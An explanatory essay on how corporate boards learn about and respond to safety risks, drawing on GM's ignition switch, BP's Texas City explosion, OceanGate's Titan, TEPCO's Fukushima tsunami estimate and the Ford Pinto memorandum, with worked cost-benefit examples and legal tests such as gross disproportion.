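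Some critics doubt that GM's leaders knew so little. Valukas' firm had worked for GM before, and the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to him that he had omitted documents in which the company's most senior managers treated stalling as a safety defect. If the group is right, the engineers' label looks much less like an innocent mistake, but that would not show that anyone had told the directors about this switch. By contrast, Congresswoman Diana DeGette said at a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016) that she was willing to believe top executives had not known, but she thought this was alarming and no excuse.

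### BP's refinery at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. The tower's relief valves opened, and hot liquid flowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a tall stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the top of the stack, and its vapour exploded. The blast injured 180 people and killed 15, all of whom were in or near office trailers that BP had placed close to the drum.

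A flare, which burns off escaping gas at the top of its stack, would have been safer, and the company's own engineers knew this. Amoco, which ran the refinery until it merged with BP at the end of 1998, had a safety standard requiring it to replace such stacks with something like a flare whenever it made a major modification. BP kept a similar rule. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that the federal workplace-safety agency cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, then dropped the citation. In 1997 Amoco replaced the unit's drum and stack with similar equipment and did not connect them to a flare. BP's engineers proposed the connection in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. Flammable material had escaped from the stack in eight serious incidents before the explosion.

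The standard was easy to read narrowly, because someone had to decide which modifications were major. It also let the company keep an old drum as long as nobody modified it. A manager could therefore put off installing the flare for years without formally refusing to.

BP ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed costs across its refineries after the merger. Late in 2004, its refining executives asked for another 25 percent cut for the following year. The manager of Texas City objected that the cut was too large for his plant and got back less than half the money. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had weakened the refinery's defences against major accidents. BP said it strongly disagreed with many of the agency's findings.

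Injury rates made the refinery look safer than it was. BP, like most of its industry, counted injuries to individual workers, and the count was falling. Most such injuries involve falls, cuts or strained backs. Preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases is a separate task, called process safety, that depends on things like sound pipework and working alarms. According to CBS News, an expert panel that BP set up at the Chemical Safety Board's urging found that the company had mistaken better injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. In 2004, three workers died in accidents at the refinery, although its injury rate was low. In January 2005, consultants told its managers that workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe.

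That panel, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), is better known as the Baker Panel, after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. It examined what happened to safety figures after they left a refinery. At each level, staff combined them with figures from other sites. By the time the figures reached the head of BP's refining and marketing business, they no longer showed how any single refinery was doing, so an acceptable average could hide a dangerous plant.

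A committee of BP's board received a yearly safety report from 1999 to 2005. These reports described risks and the steps that managers proposed to take, but BP had no good way of finding out whether the steps worked. The Baker Panel concluded that the board had relied on what management presented to it and had not made sure that management ran an effective system for process safety. The panel could not determine whether executives had not received the warnings about particular refineries or had received them and not responded effectively.

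The Chemical Safety Board was harsher about the directors, finding that they had not overseen the prevention of major accidents effectively and that none of them had the job of checking it. In the statement announcing its report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. BP did so in 2010, after the Gulf of Mexico blowout, choosing Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had sat on the Baker Panel.

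### How information gets lost on the way up

Someone has to classify a problem before anyone can report it, usually early and with little evidence. The classification then determines which staff work on the problem and where later investigators look. To meet its reporting duties to the regulator, GM kept a database of possible defects sorted into 24 vehicle systems. The ignition switch was not one of them, and engineers had logged the stalling in a separate system that the database did not include. An investigator who searched the database for airbag failures in 2007 would not have found the stalling reports of 2004. According to Valukas, the engineers made an honest mistake. Such mistakes make classification especially hard to police, because engineers who do not think a problem affects safety will not mention it when asked whether they have safety problems to report.

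Filtering can also keep serious problems from the board even when everyone is fairly conscientious. Suppose information passes through five people between an engineer and the board, and each passes on 70 percent of the serious problems he hears about. Only about 17 percent (0.7⁵) would reach the directors. The real figure could be higher, because a problem that alarms one manager will probably alarm the next, or lower if people hold back. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that some GM employees were reluctant to raise concerns that might delay a new car, and that a few feared retaliation. The Chemical Safety Board found similar fears at Texas City.

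BP's filter worked by averaging, while GM's legal department filtered cases by settlement size. A $5 million limit makes sense for controlling spending, but it is a poor measure of danger because the size of a settlement depends on such things as the victim's earnings and the strength of the evidence. A defect could kill twenty people without any of the cases reaching the general counsel if each settled for less than the limit.

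A board that watches the wrong number may do worse than one that watches none, because good results discourage questions. Directors like injury rates because injuries are common enough for the rate to change from year to year. Explosions are so rare that their absence proves little. A refinery with a 2 percent chance of a major explosion each year has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one. If the annual risk doubled, that chance would still be 66 percent. To detect such a change, directors have to look at more common problems that can lead to an explosion, such as leaks, overdue inspections, failed alarms and stack releases like the eight at Texas City.

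Lawyers can also discourage employees from recording information. Several GM employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Staff treated "stall" as a "hot" word, and product investigators removed it from a bulletin to dealers. They had some reason for caution, since anyone who sues a carmaker can demand its documents and show them to a jury. But their caution left later investigators unable to find out who had rejected a repair in 2005, or why. Engineers may think that they protect the company by writing nothing down, and a board can then learn very little, even if its directors keep full minutes for legal reasons.

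Finally, many departures are too small to report individually. One weak switch is trivial in a company that makes millions of cars. At Texas City, the drum without a flare had been there for decades, the trailers were temporary, and operators were used to high liquid levels in the tower when they started the unit. A manager who sent any one of these facts to the board in London would have looked foolish. Together, they meant that a crowd of people was beside an open stack when the tower was most likely to overflow. Nobody below the board was responsible for considering these facts together, and BP's reports to the directors did not present them together either.

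### What should have to reach the board?

Directors can fairly reply that no board could have caught DeGiorgio's decision, because a car has thousands of parts and engineers accept small deviations all the time. More reporting might even make matters worse. GM's directors were already reading individual customers' letters, and another thousand pages on torque would have made the warnings harder to find.

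The reply is sound for 2002. It is much weaker for 2011, when GM's staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures in fatal crashes and suspected the switch, and lawyers were warning them that a jury could punish the company. By then the directors only had to ask why people were dying in Cobalts and who was in charge of finding out, which required no engineering knowledge. A sensible threshold would therefore leave nearly all engineering choices where they are and send the board the few that are no longer only engineering questions.

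The table tests five candidate thresholds against the two cases.

| What would have to go to the board | GM's switch | BP's drum | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any departure that could kill several people, however unlikely | No. The engineers saw no danger. | Yes, in 1997 or 2002 | The people who want the departure may also judge the danger |
| Any departure still open after two years | No. Nobody recorded it. | Yes, if someone had logged the missing flare as a departure | Catches only what is on file |
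| A written objection from a safety specialist or plant manager | No known objection | Probably in 2004, over the budget | Needs someone willing to object |
| A third death or serious release with a similar pattern | Yes, by 2011 at the latest | Yes, years before the explosion | Harm may come first, and someone must see the pattern |
| A lawyer's warning of punitive damages, whatever the settlement | Yes, in 2010 | No | Harm comes first, and lawyers may soften their letters |

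Only the row about repeated harm would have been enough for both companies, and it works too late for the first victims. There is a strong case for combining it with the severity test, which can work before anyone dies. It might have done so at Texas City, where every engineer involved knew that the stack could release flammable vapour. A count of deaths or releases does not depend on anyone having understood the danger, so it could have worked at GM, where the engineers had not. The numbers in the table are guesses, and each company would have to adjust them. A large carmaker faces many claims after fatal crashes that have nothing to do with a defect, so a threshold of three deaths in any one model would be far too sensitive. A better threshold would be three crashes in which the airbags of the same model failed for no known reason.

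Price alone should not be the test, as the $5 million settlement illustrates. Nor should the project's managers alone decide whether a departure meets the severity test. Each year, the company could have people from outside the project reclassify a random sample of closed problems. If 5 percent of closed problems were mislabelled, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The reviewers would still have to recognise the mistake. In 2005 that would have required someone who knew that the Cobalt's airbags shut down with the ignition. Some people in the GM departments that designed the airbags knew this.

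After the recall, GM appointed Jeff Boyer as head of vehicle safety and told him to update the board regularly, according to The Truth About Cars' *GM Hires New Safety Czar* (2014). In June 2014 the board also created a separate committee for operating risk. Both steps make it more likely that directors hear about a known danger, but they help less when an engineer has classified the danger as a customer satisfaction issue.

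How the news is presented matters too. GM's directors heard about the recall at their monthly meeting in February 2014, but it was presented so routinely that the chairman, Theodore Solso, only vaguely remembered it. "It was a large recall. There were probably cost estimates," he told the New York Times, as quoted by Deadline Detroit. The directors would have found it harder to forget a paper that gave the number of deaths, the year staff first noticed the fault and the name of whoever had been responsible for it since.

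## What happens when leaders know of the standard and decline it?

Unlike the directors of General Motors and BP, Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, could not say that nobody had told him. His company built and operated the Titan submersible, and in 2019 it published a blog post explaining why no outside body had certified the vessel. Executives at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) knew by 2008 of a calculation that a tsunami could flood their nuclear plant at Fukushima. They asked for more research rather than rejecting the calculation, and the tsunami struck before the research was finished.

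### What certification involves

A classification society is an organisation of engineers that writes technical rules for ships and checks vessels against them. Governments and insurers rely on its judgement. One such society, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), has classed about 100 submersibles since the 1960s. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), ABS reviews the design, certifies the materials and equipment, and checks that the builder follows the rules when building and testing the vessel. Its surveyors then return throughout the vessel's life to examine the hull and watch a test dive.

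OceanGate knew this procedure, because its first submersible, the steel-hulled Antipodes, already had an ABS class when the company bought it in 2009. Titan was meant to carry five people to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Vessels that dive so deep usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. Such a hull typically holds no more than three people. OceanGate instead chose a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. Carbon fibre is light, so the vessel would be cheaper to transport.

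None of the major classification societies had rules for carbon-fibre pressure hulls that carry people underwater. ABS did not permit the material for such hulls. It could consider novel designs but had never used that option to class a carbon-fibre hull. DNV, another large society, considered carbon fibre unsuitable for heavy compression.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has a procedure for approving new materials, but its prototype tests are severe. Three full-size hulls must survive six times the maximum working pressure. For a vessel that visits the Titanic, that is roughly twice the pressure at the deepest point in the ocean. The builder must also pressurise a full-size hull repeatedly. The number of dives allowed is 1,000 less than half the number of cycles, so a hull would need 2,200 cycles to qualify for 100 dives. An independent body must witness all the tests.

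The claim that OceanGate could have had Titan certified is therefore only partly true. The company could have bought or built a conventional vessel and had that certified instead, but its co-founder told investigators that it could not afford manufacturers' prices. It could also have submitted the carbon-fibre design, but that would have meant years of tests and a fair chance of refusal. It never applied to ABS. Once OceanGate had settled on carbon fibre, accepting the standard might have meant giving up the design, which made the standard much easier to decline.

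### OceanGate's case against certification

In its blog post "Why Isn't Titan Classed?", OceanGate argued that most accidents at sea result from operators' mistakes, which a certified hull does not prevent. Surveyors visit once a year at best, whereas OceanGate said it monitored the hull in real time and completed a 25-point risk assessment before each dive. The company complained that classification societies could take several years to approve a new idea, and it called having to brief outsiders on every innovation "anathema" to rapid progress.

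The point about operators is correct, but it shows only that certification is not enough. A company can have its hull certified and also train its pilots well. The complaint about delay is more serious. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's investigation, wanted stronger oversight but also "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts" (US Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). Industry leaders told his board that the 150-foot limit for inspected passenger submersibles might push companies to operate outside the rules.

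The monitoring system was a poor substitute for certification. Its sensors measured strain in the hull and picked up the sounds of damage to the carbon fibre. An engineer from the University of Washington testified that such data could help the company decide between dives whether to retire a hull, but that the system was not designed to predict a sudden failure during a dive. Employees said that pilots had to abandon a dive if the sounds passed a set level. Investigators found no written rule requiring this, and no dive abandoned because of a warning from the system. A former director of engineering said his team had wanted an audible alarm but Rush had refused.

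OceanGate could also point out that its passengers had agreed to the risk. They signed a waiver that mentioned death nine times and stated that no regulatory body had certified the vessel. The people who died in GM's Cobalts had no such warning. The passengers' consent is probably the best argument for letting OceanGate decide for itself, since adults may climb dangerous mountains if they wish. But they saw the final waiver only after they had paid, usually $250,000 in recent years, and travelled to the port. It also said that the vessel had made nearly 90 dives, but the hull they were about to enter had made 35. An earlier hull, since scrapped, had made most of the others.

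No law obliged OceanGate to apply to ABS for certification, but without it the company had few lawful ways to carry passengers. American law requires a US Coast Guard certificate for any submersible that carries even one paying passenger, and Titan had none. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", which the Coast Guard regarded as a way of concealing that they were passengers. In 2019 the company asked about registering Titan in the Bahamas. The Bahamian authorities replied that they required a classification society's approval, and they never heard from OceanGate again. Titan ended up with no registration in any country.

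### The warnings

In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first Titan before the engineers handed it over to his department. His report listed 26 items that needed correction or further attention, and he did not want the vessel used in trials until the company had dealt with them. The next day he argued for more hull tests in a two-hour meeting with Rush and other senior staff. Rush, who recorded the meeting, said the company had hired Lochridge for his careful attention to safety, but that his views were now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate dismissed him four days later, and its letter said he and Rush were at an impasse over the hull.

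Lochridge complained to the federal workplace-safety agency, which had a backlog and never began to investigate. OceanGate sued him, and he withdrew the complaint that December.

In March 2018 a group of submersible specialists drafted a letter warning Rush that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe. More than twenty people signed it. The board of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body many of them belonged to, thought the letter fell outside its bylaws and would not send it. Rush received a draft anyway. He called the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to say he was displeased and was leaving the association.

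Rush took Titan down to 3,939 metres by himself in December 2018. In April 2019 he dived again with three others. One of them, an experienced submersible operator, heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull and wrote to Rush that the material there might be breaking down. OceanGate's director of engineering then refused to approve that summer's trip to the Titanic, and in May a pilot found a crack about four feet long behind the hull's lining. The company told customers it had cancelled the trip because of a problem with the support ship, and did not mention the crack. It dismissed the director of engineering soon afterwards.

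OceanGate heeded the warnings that time and retired the hull before it killed anyone, because a senior engineer withheld his approval and someone looked behind the lining. But by the summer of 2023, the company had no director of engineering.

The second hull, also a carbon-fibre cylinder, made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it took passengers to the Titanic. In July 2022, at the end of Dive 80, people on board heard a loud bang near the surface. The NTSB concluded in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) that layers of the hull had probably separated, and that OceanGate should have taken the vessel out of service immediately. The strain readings changed after that dive, but OceanGate's analysis did not reveal this. Titan then spent the winter in a car park in Newfoundland, and OceanGate never ordered the protective cover that the storage firm had offered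 for $1,750.

On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,346 metres, killing Rush and the four others on board. The US Coast Guard thinks freezing, thawing and rough towing probably weakened the hull after the bang. The NTSB agrees the hull was damaged further but does not say what caused the damage. It found that the probable cause of the implosion was OceanGate's inadequate engineering, and that American rules and voluntary guidance had been too weak to make the company follow established industry standards.

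Certification surveyors would very likely have stopped OceanGate from carrying passengers in the hull that failed and killed five people, although they might have done so by ending the project. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that OceanGate had never checked whether the finished cylinder was as strong as its designers assumed. Surveyors look for that kind of gap when they certify materials and attend tests.

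### A board that met but did not decide

OceanGate's bylaws gave its board authority over the company. The board had six members at the time of the accident and met regularly. But the US Coast Guard found that Rush largely controlled what the directors heard, and that the board served mainly as "a figurehead to add credibility" to the company's operations.

Much of the evidence comes from one director, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral who joined in 2013. A press release said he would bring regulatory expertise, but he told investigators that he had none and had repeatedly said so to Rush. The director, who still called Rush a hero, recalled that Rush told the board what the company was going to do, that the directors asked some general questions, and that nobody ever objected. He could not recall any director raising a concern about whether Titan complied with regulations.

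The blog post on certification was public, but it's less clear what the directors knew about the hull. The dismissed director of engineering reported that Rush told him two directors thought OceanGate should have known the cracked hull was compromised, and that somebody had to take responsibility. He said Rush added that it would not be Rush himself. This account is second-hand and comes from a man who had lost his job over the matter. If it is accurate, at least two directors knew four years before the implosion that a hull of this kind had failed. The Coast Guard puts nearly all the blame on Rush for sidelining his board. That may understate the responsibility of the directors, who had the authority to hire an outside engineer.

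Rush held several jobs that the company's manual treated as separate. The manual called for a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who held the post, and several employees regarded Rush as the safety officer by default. The manual also let a mission director on the surface cancel a dive. In July 2021, when equipment failed near the Titanic, the mission director repeatedly told Rush to drop a tray of weights so Titan could rise. Rush refused because there was no spare tray for later dives, and he planned to wait on the seabed for up to 24 hours until another set of weights came loose. He relented only after the crew released some weights without losing the tray.

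Unlike managers who skip a safeguard at other people's risk, Rush piloted Titan himself on its first deep crewed dive and its last, so he must have believed it was reasonably safe. Outside certification helps guard against sincere mistakes as well as bad incentives. A founder willing to risk his own life may be especially hard for his staff to contradict.

### TEPCO and the 15.7-metre tsunami

In 2002 a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off the country's north-east coast. The assessment concluded that a large earthquake of a type that causes unusually big tsunamis could occur anywhere along the offshore trench, including off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. It estimated the chance of one within thirty years at about 20 percent for the whole trench and about 6 percent for any particular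 stretch.

The assessment did not mention TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant or tell power companies to do anything. Earlier that year, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. It relied more on past earthquakes, and TEPCO used it to calculate a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres. The company could therefore say that it was following its industry's standard, but a government body had now given a reason to think the standard was too lenient.

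TEPCO had to recheck the plant when the regulator issued new earthquake guidelines in 2006. Its engineers asked a subsidiary to work out what the 2002 assessment would mean for the site, and in 2008 the subsidiary estimated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The ground around the four oldest reactors was only 10 metres above sea level.

Staff took the estimate to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, in June 2008. At a second meeting in July, they told him that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study whether the assessment was a sound basis for protecting the plant. TEPCO would keep using the society's existing method in the meantime.

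The danger came up at least once in front of TEPCO's most senior leaders. In February 2009 its chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and its president, Masataka Shimizu, attended a meeting on earthquake safety at which a manager, Masao Yoshida, remarked that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. The meeting led to no new protection for the plant. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre estimate to its regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 15 metres and cut off the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

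Muto postponed the decision on protecting the plant. He did not refuse, and nobody signed a waiver or rewrote a rule. Postponing is easier to defend than refusing because the person who postpones can agree that the warning may be right. But for the next two and a half years, the plant had the same defences against a 15-metre wave as if he had rejected the estimate. Postponement is a departure from the standard for as long as it lasts. A refinery manager who suspends yearly valve tests while consultants study the best interval has already departed from the standard, even if the consultants end up recommending yearly tests.

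Postponement is also hard for directors to notice. They can approve or overrule a refusal, but when they read in a board paper that experts are studying the tsunami risk, it sounds like good management.

### What the courts decided

TEPCO's shareholders sued five former directors on the company's behalf. Japanese directors can be liable for carelessness, so the shareholders did not have to prove the bad faith that Delaware's duty of oversight requires. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the directors to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, about $92 billion at the exchange rate the Taipei Times (2025) used. The four were Katsumata, Shimizu, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, the former head of the nuclear division.

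The District Court considered the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable and held that the company's managers therefore had to act on it. It accepted that Muto could reasonably consult the civil engineers, but faulted the directors for leaving the plant unprotected while they waited, when they could have made the main buildings watertight.

The Tokyo High Court reversed the order on 6 June 2025. Presiding judge Toshikazu Kino agreed that TEPCO should have respected the assessment (Nuclear Engineering International), but he found that the directors could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*). The experts' long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The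 shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

Both courts took the assessment seriously, but they disagreed about what a company must do with a respectable forecast that other experts doubt. The High Court's view protects directors from being judged in hindsight. Officials and scientists publish many warnings about events that mostly don't happen in any given decade, and it is easy to pick out the one that mattered afterwards. The weakness of this view is that a forecast of a rare event seldom becomes urgent until it is too late to build defences, so directors who are allowed to wait for urgency may never have to prepare for a tsunami.

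Prosecutors had declined to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens forced a criminal trial of Katsumata, Muto and Takekuro over deaths, including those of patients evacuated from a hospital. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and an appeal court upheld the verdict, as The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* reported. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court let the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro stand. It dismissed Katsumata's case because he had died, according to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an article by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power.

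These acquittals conflict with the 2022 order less than they seem to. A criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil order. The trial court also focused on whether the three men should have shut the plant down until they had protected it, and it wanted firmer evidence than the assessment for such a drastic step. The civil court in 2022 considered cheaper measures that would have let the plant keep running.

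Residents who had lost their homes sued TEPCO and the government. TEPCO's liability to them became final in March 2022, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. Three months later the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the government was not liable. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would probably have built a seawall designed for the tsunami estimated in 2008. They concluded that the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction, would have got past that wall. The dissenting judge thought TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight.

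### When does uncertain science justify waiting?

Waiting can be sensible if further study might change the decision and little is likely to go wrong in the meantime. Muto had some grounds for thinking this applied to the seawall. It was expensive, engineers disagreed about the assessment, and a wall in the wrong place would have been useless.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a sceptical director in 2008 gave the assessment only a one-in-ten chance of being right. Suppose also that, if it was right, the plant faced a 1-in-500 chance each year of a tsunami that would destroy it, which is close to the assessment's figure for a single stretch of the trench. The director would then put the yearly risk at 1 in 5,000. If a disaster would cost TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, each year of waiting had an expected cost of about 2.7 billion yen, excluding any harm to residents that the company did not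 pay for.

On those numbers, a director could defend a year or two of study before spending tens of billions of yen on a wall, but could not easily defend doing nothing in the meantime. Any temporary safeguard that was likely to work and cost well under 2.7 billion yen a year would have been worth adopting immediately. The inputs are guesses, and the 13.3 trillion yen figure comes from hindsight, but a director would have had to be far more sceptical than this to conclude that the plant needed no extra protection during the study.

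Such safeguards were available. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have put an emergency power source on higher ground, according to the Taipei Times. The disaster provides some evidence that this would have helped. Reactors 5 and 6 stood on slightly higher ground, where one air-cooled generator survived the flood and supplied enough power to keep both safe. Two similar generators survived near the other reactors, but they were useless because water had ruined their switchboards. TEPCO would have had to protect the switchboards as well, by raising them or fitting watertight doors. Either would have been a much smaller job than building a seawall.

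OceanGate had even simpler options. In 2018 it lowered the first Titan, with nobody inside, to 4,000 metres on a line. It could have done the same repeatedly with the second hull before selling seats. After the bang in 2022, it could have kept the vessel ashore until someone competent had examined the hull and the data.

OceanGate would have been safer if it had waited, because passengers were at risk only when the submersible was in use. TEPCO's reactors were already running, so every month of study left the plant exposed for another month. Calling for more research can therefore be reckless when a plant is already operating, even though it is cautious for a new product. Before directors agree to a delay, they should find out what will keep operating during it.

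Directors should also find out who will do the research and when it will end. Many members of the civil engineers' committee that advised on tsunamis worked for power companies, which would have had to pay for any stricter standard. That does not prove the committee was biased, but a board might want a second opinion from people with no such financial interest. Without an end date, a study can go on so long that the company in effect declines the standard without anyone having decided to.

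Many competent people at TEPCO knew about the estimate, and each could reasonably feel that he had dealt with it. The engineers had reported it to Muto, and Muto had referred it to the experts. The chairman and president had heard only a remark in a long meeting. If one of them had asked Yoshida what would protect the reactors until the study was finished, somebody would have had to answer that there would be no new protection during that time.

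The same question would have achieved less at OceanGate, because Rush would have answered it himself, and he sincerely believed in his monitoring system. The directors needed to hear from someone who disagreed with him. In January 2018 OceanGate had such an employee. He had put his objections in writing, and the directors could have asked to meet him without Rush in the room.

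## How do cost estimates shape the decision?

When managers propose a departure, they usually say what compliance would cost, as TEPCO's staff did for the seawall. Some also put a price on the harm that compliance would prevent. The most famous such calculation is in a 1973 Ford memorandum, and popular accounts misstate what Ford used it for.

### The Ford memorandum

The memorandum concerned a proposed federal rule limiting how much fuel a car could leak after rolling over. Ford's analysts estimated how many deaths, burns and vehicle fires the rule would prevent, put a dollar value on each, and compared the total with the cost of modifying the vehicles. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprints their figures.

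| | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of modifying cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The arithmetic is correct, although the memorandum rounds the cost down to $137 million. The rule would have cost about 2.8 times as much as the harm it would have prevented. That result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. If the analysts had valued a death at about $570,000 and raised the value of a burn in proportion, the costs and benefits would have been equal.

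*Pinto Madness* (1977), an article in Mother Jones, made the memorandum famous. The Pinto was a small Ford whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. According to the article, Ford waited eight years to make cheap improvements because its cost-benefit analysis showed that making them sooner would not be profitable.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in 1991 in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case", whose findings Page (2002) summarises in *A Voice of Reason*. Ford had prepared the memorandum for the regulator, NHTSA, to argue against the rollover rule. It did not concern rear-end collisions, and it covered every vehicle the rule would affect, not only Pintos. The $200,000 per death was NHTSA's own figure and consisted mostly of lost earnings. The memorandum also dates from 1973, three years after the Pinto went on sale, so Ford's designers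 cannot have relied on it.

The analysts compared the cost of the changes with the harm to society. They did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits, so they did not work out whether the changes would be profitable, either. Schwartz thought $200,000 for a death was within the range of acceptable advocacy at the time. Page finds the $67,000 for a burn extraordinarily low, because juries award large sums for the kind of suffering severe burns cause.

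### What Ford's managers knew about the Pinto

To save $9 a car, Ford left out several features that would have made rear-end collisions easier to survive. Schwartz concluded that a reasonable person could blame the company for leaving them out.

Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice president, wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and sell for no more than $2,000. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's stylists worked ahead of its engineers, and their design put the fuel tank behind the rear axle with only nine or ten inches of crushable space. When Ford crashed a production Pinto at 21 miles per hour, a bolt head punctured the tank. Another Pinto, with two reinforcing members that cost $2.40, leaked no fuel at 20 miles per hour. Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision with a much larger car at 34 to 38 miles per hour for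 $15.30 a car. In 1972 a larger car hit a stalled Pinto at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned Richard Grimshaw, who was thirteen.

The crash-test results went up the reporting line to the vice presidents who approved the car. In April 1971 one of them, Harold MacDonald, chaired a meeting about what it would cost to meet a rear-impact standard that the government had proposed but not yet adopted. Engineers recommended saving $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add a protective "flak suit" or a bladder to the tanks of all affected Ford models. They hoped further tests would show that a stronger rear structure was enough. The passage the court quotes includes the price of the parts and the saving, but no estimate of how many people might be burned in the meantime.

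This report is much better evidence of how Ford made the decision than the 1973 memorandum. It leaves the deaths out altogether rather than putting too low a price on life.

The court's account favours the plaintiffs because an appeal court has to read the evidence in favour of the side that won the verdict. The plaintiffs' main witness on management's motives was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests. According to Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), Copp later said he had also been a major source for the Mother Jones article, so the article and the trial are not independent evidence. But the 1971 report was Ford's own, and Copp's successor admitted that the test results had gone to his superiors.

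The Pinto was also not unusually dangerous overall. Danley, citing Schwartz, reports 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. The Pinto did worse in rear-end fires, with 2.74 deaths a year per million cars, compared with 2.24 for its competitors.

As a rough check, fitting the features to a million cars at $9 each would cost $9 million. At the memorandum's values, one death and one serious burn together count for $267,000, so the features would have to prevent about 34 of each to justify the cost. A million Pintos would have about 27 deaths in rear-end fires over ten years, and the features could not have prevented them all. Using NHTSA's 1973 value for a life, Ford could therefore have argued that the $9 was not worth spending. The US Department of Transportation now values a life at more than $13 million. At that value, the features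 would clearly have been worth the money, even after adjusting the $9 for inflation.

### Whose losses count?

Both calculations compare the cost of a safeguard with an expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. American courts use a version of this comparison to decide whether someone was negligent. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, skipping a precaution is not negligent if it costs more than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

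Suppose a company is considering a $40 million safeguard for a plant with ten years left to run. Without the safeguard, the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a major accident. The safeguard would reduce that chance to zero. An accident would cost the company $2 billion in damage, lost business and compensation. The total cost to everyone, including the company, would be $10 billion.

Over ten years, the company's expected loss is 10 × 1/1,000 × $2 billion, or $20 million. The safeguard costs twice that, so a manager who counts only the company's losses will refuse it. But the expected loss to everyone is $100 million, two and a half times the cost of the safeguard. The manager and the neighbours may therefore disagree about whether to install it even if they agree about the engineering and the probability.

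The company's decision also depends on the probability. If the yearly chance is 1 in 300, its own expected loss rises to about $67 million and the safeguard pays for itself. The break-even point is 1 in 500 for the company and 1 in 2,500 when everyone's losses are counted. Between those two probabilities, a company that considers only its own losses will reject a safeguard that is worth its cost to society as a whole.

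A 1973 internal memorandum at General Motors apparently made the narrower comparison that many people believe Ford made, between the cost of preventing fuel fires and the cost of compensating the families of people who died in them. This account comes from Beasley Allen, an American law firm, and calls for some caution because the firm also repeats the popular story about Ford.

### Gross disproportion

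British law favours safety when weighing cost against risk. In a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may refuse the precaution only if it proves that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. If Texas City had been in Britain, BP would have faced this test when it chose a cheaper option than a flare.

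No statute defines how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. British regulators have mentioned factors from about two to ten, with higher factors for greater dangers. The table applies a factor of three to the invented plant and treats the whole $10 billion as legally relevant harm.

| Yearly chance of an accident | Expected loss to the company | Expected loss to everyone | Counting only the company's losses | Counting everyone's losses | Gross disproportion |
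|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | $67 million | $333 million | Install | Install | Install |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | $100 million | Refuse | Install | Install |
| 1 in 5,000 | $4 million | $20 million | Refuse | Refuse | Install |
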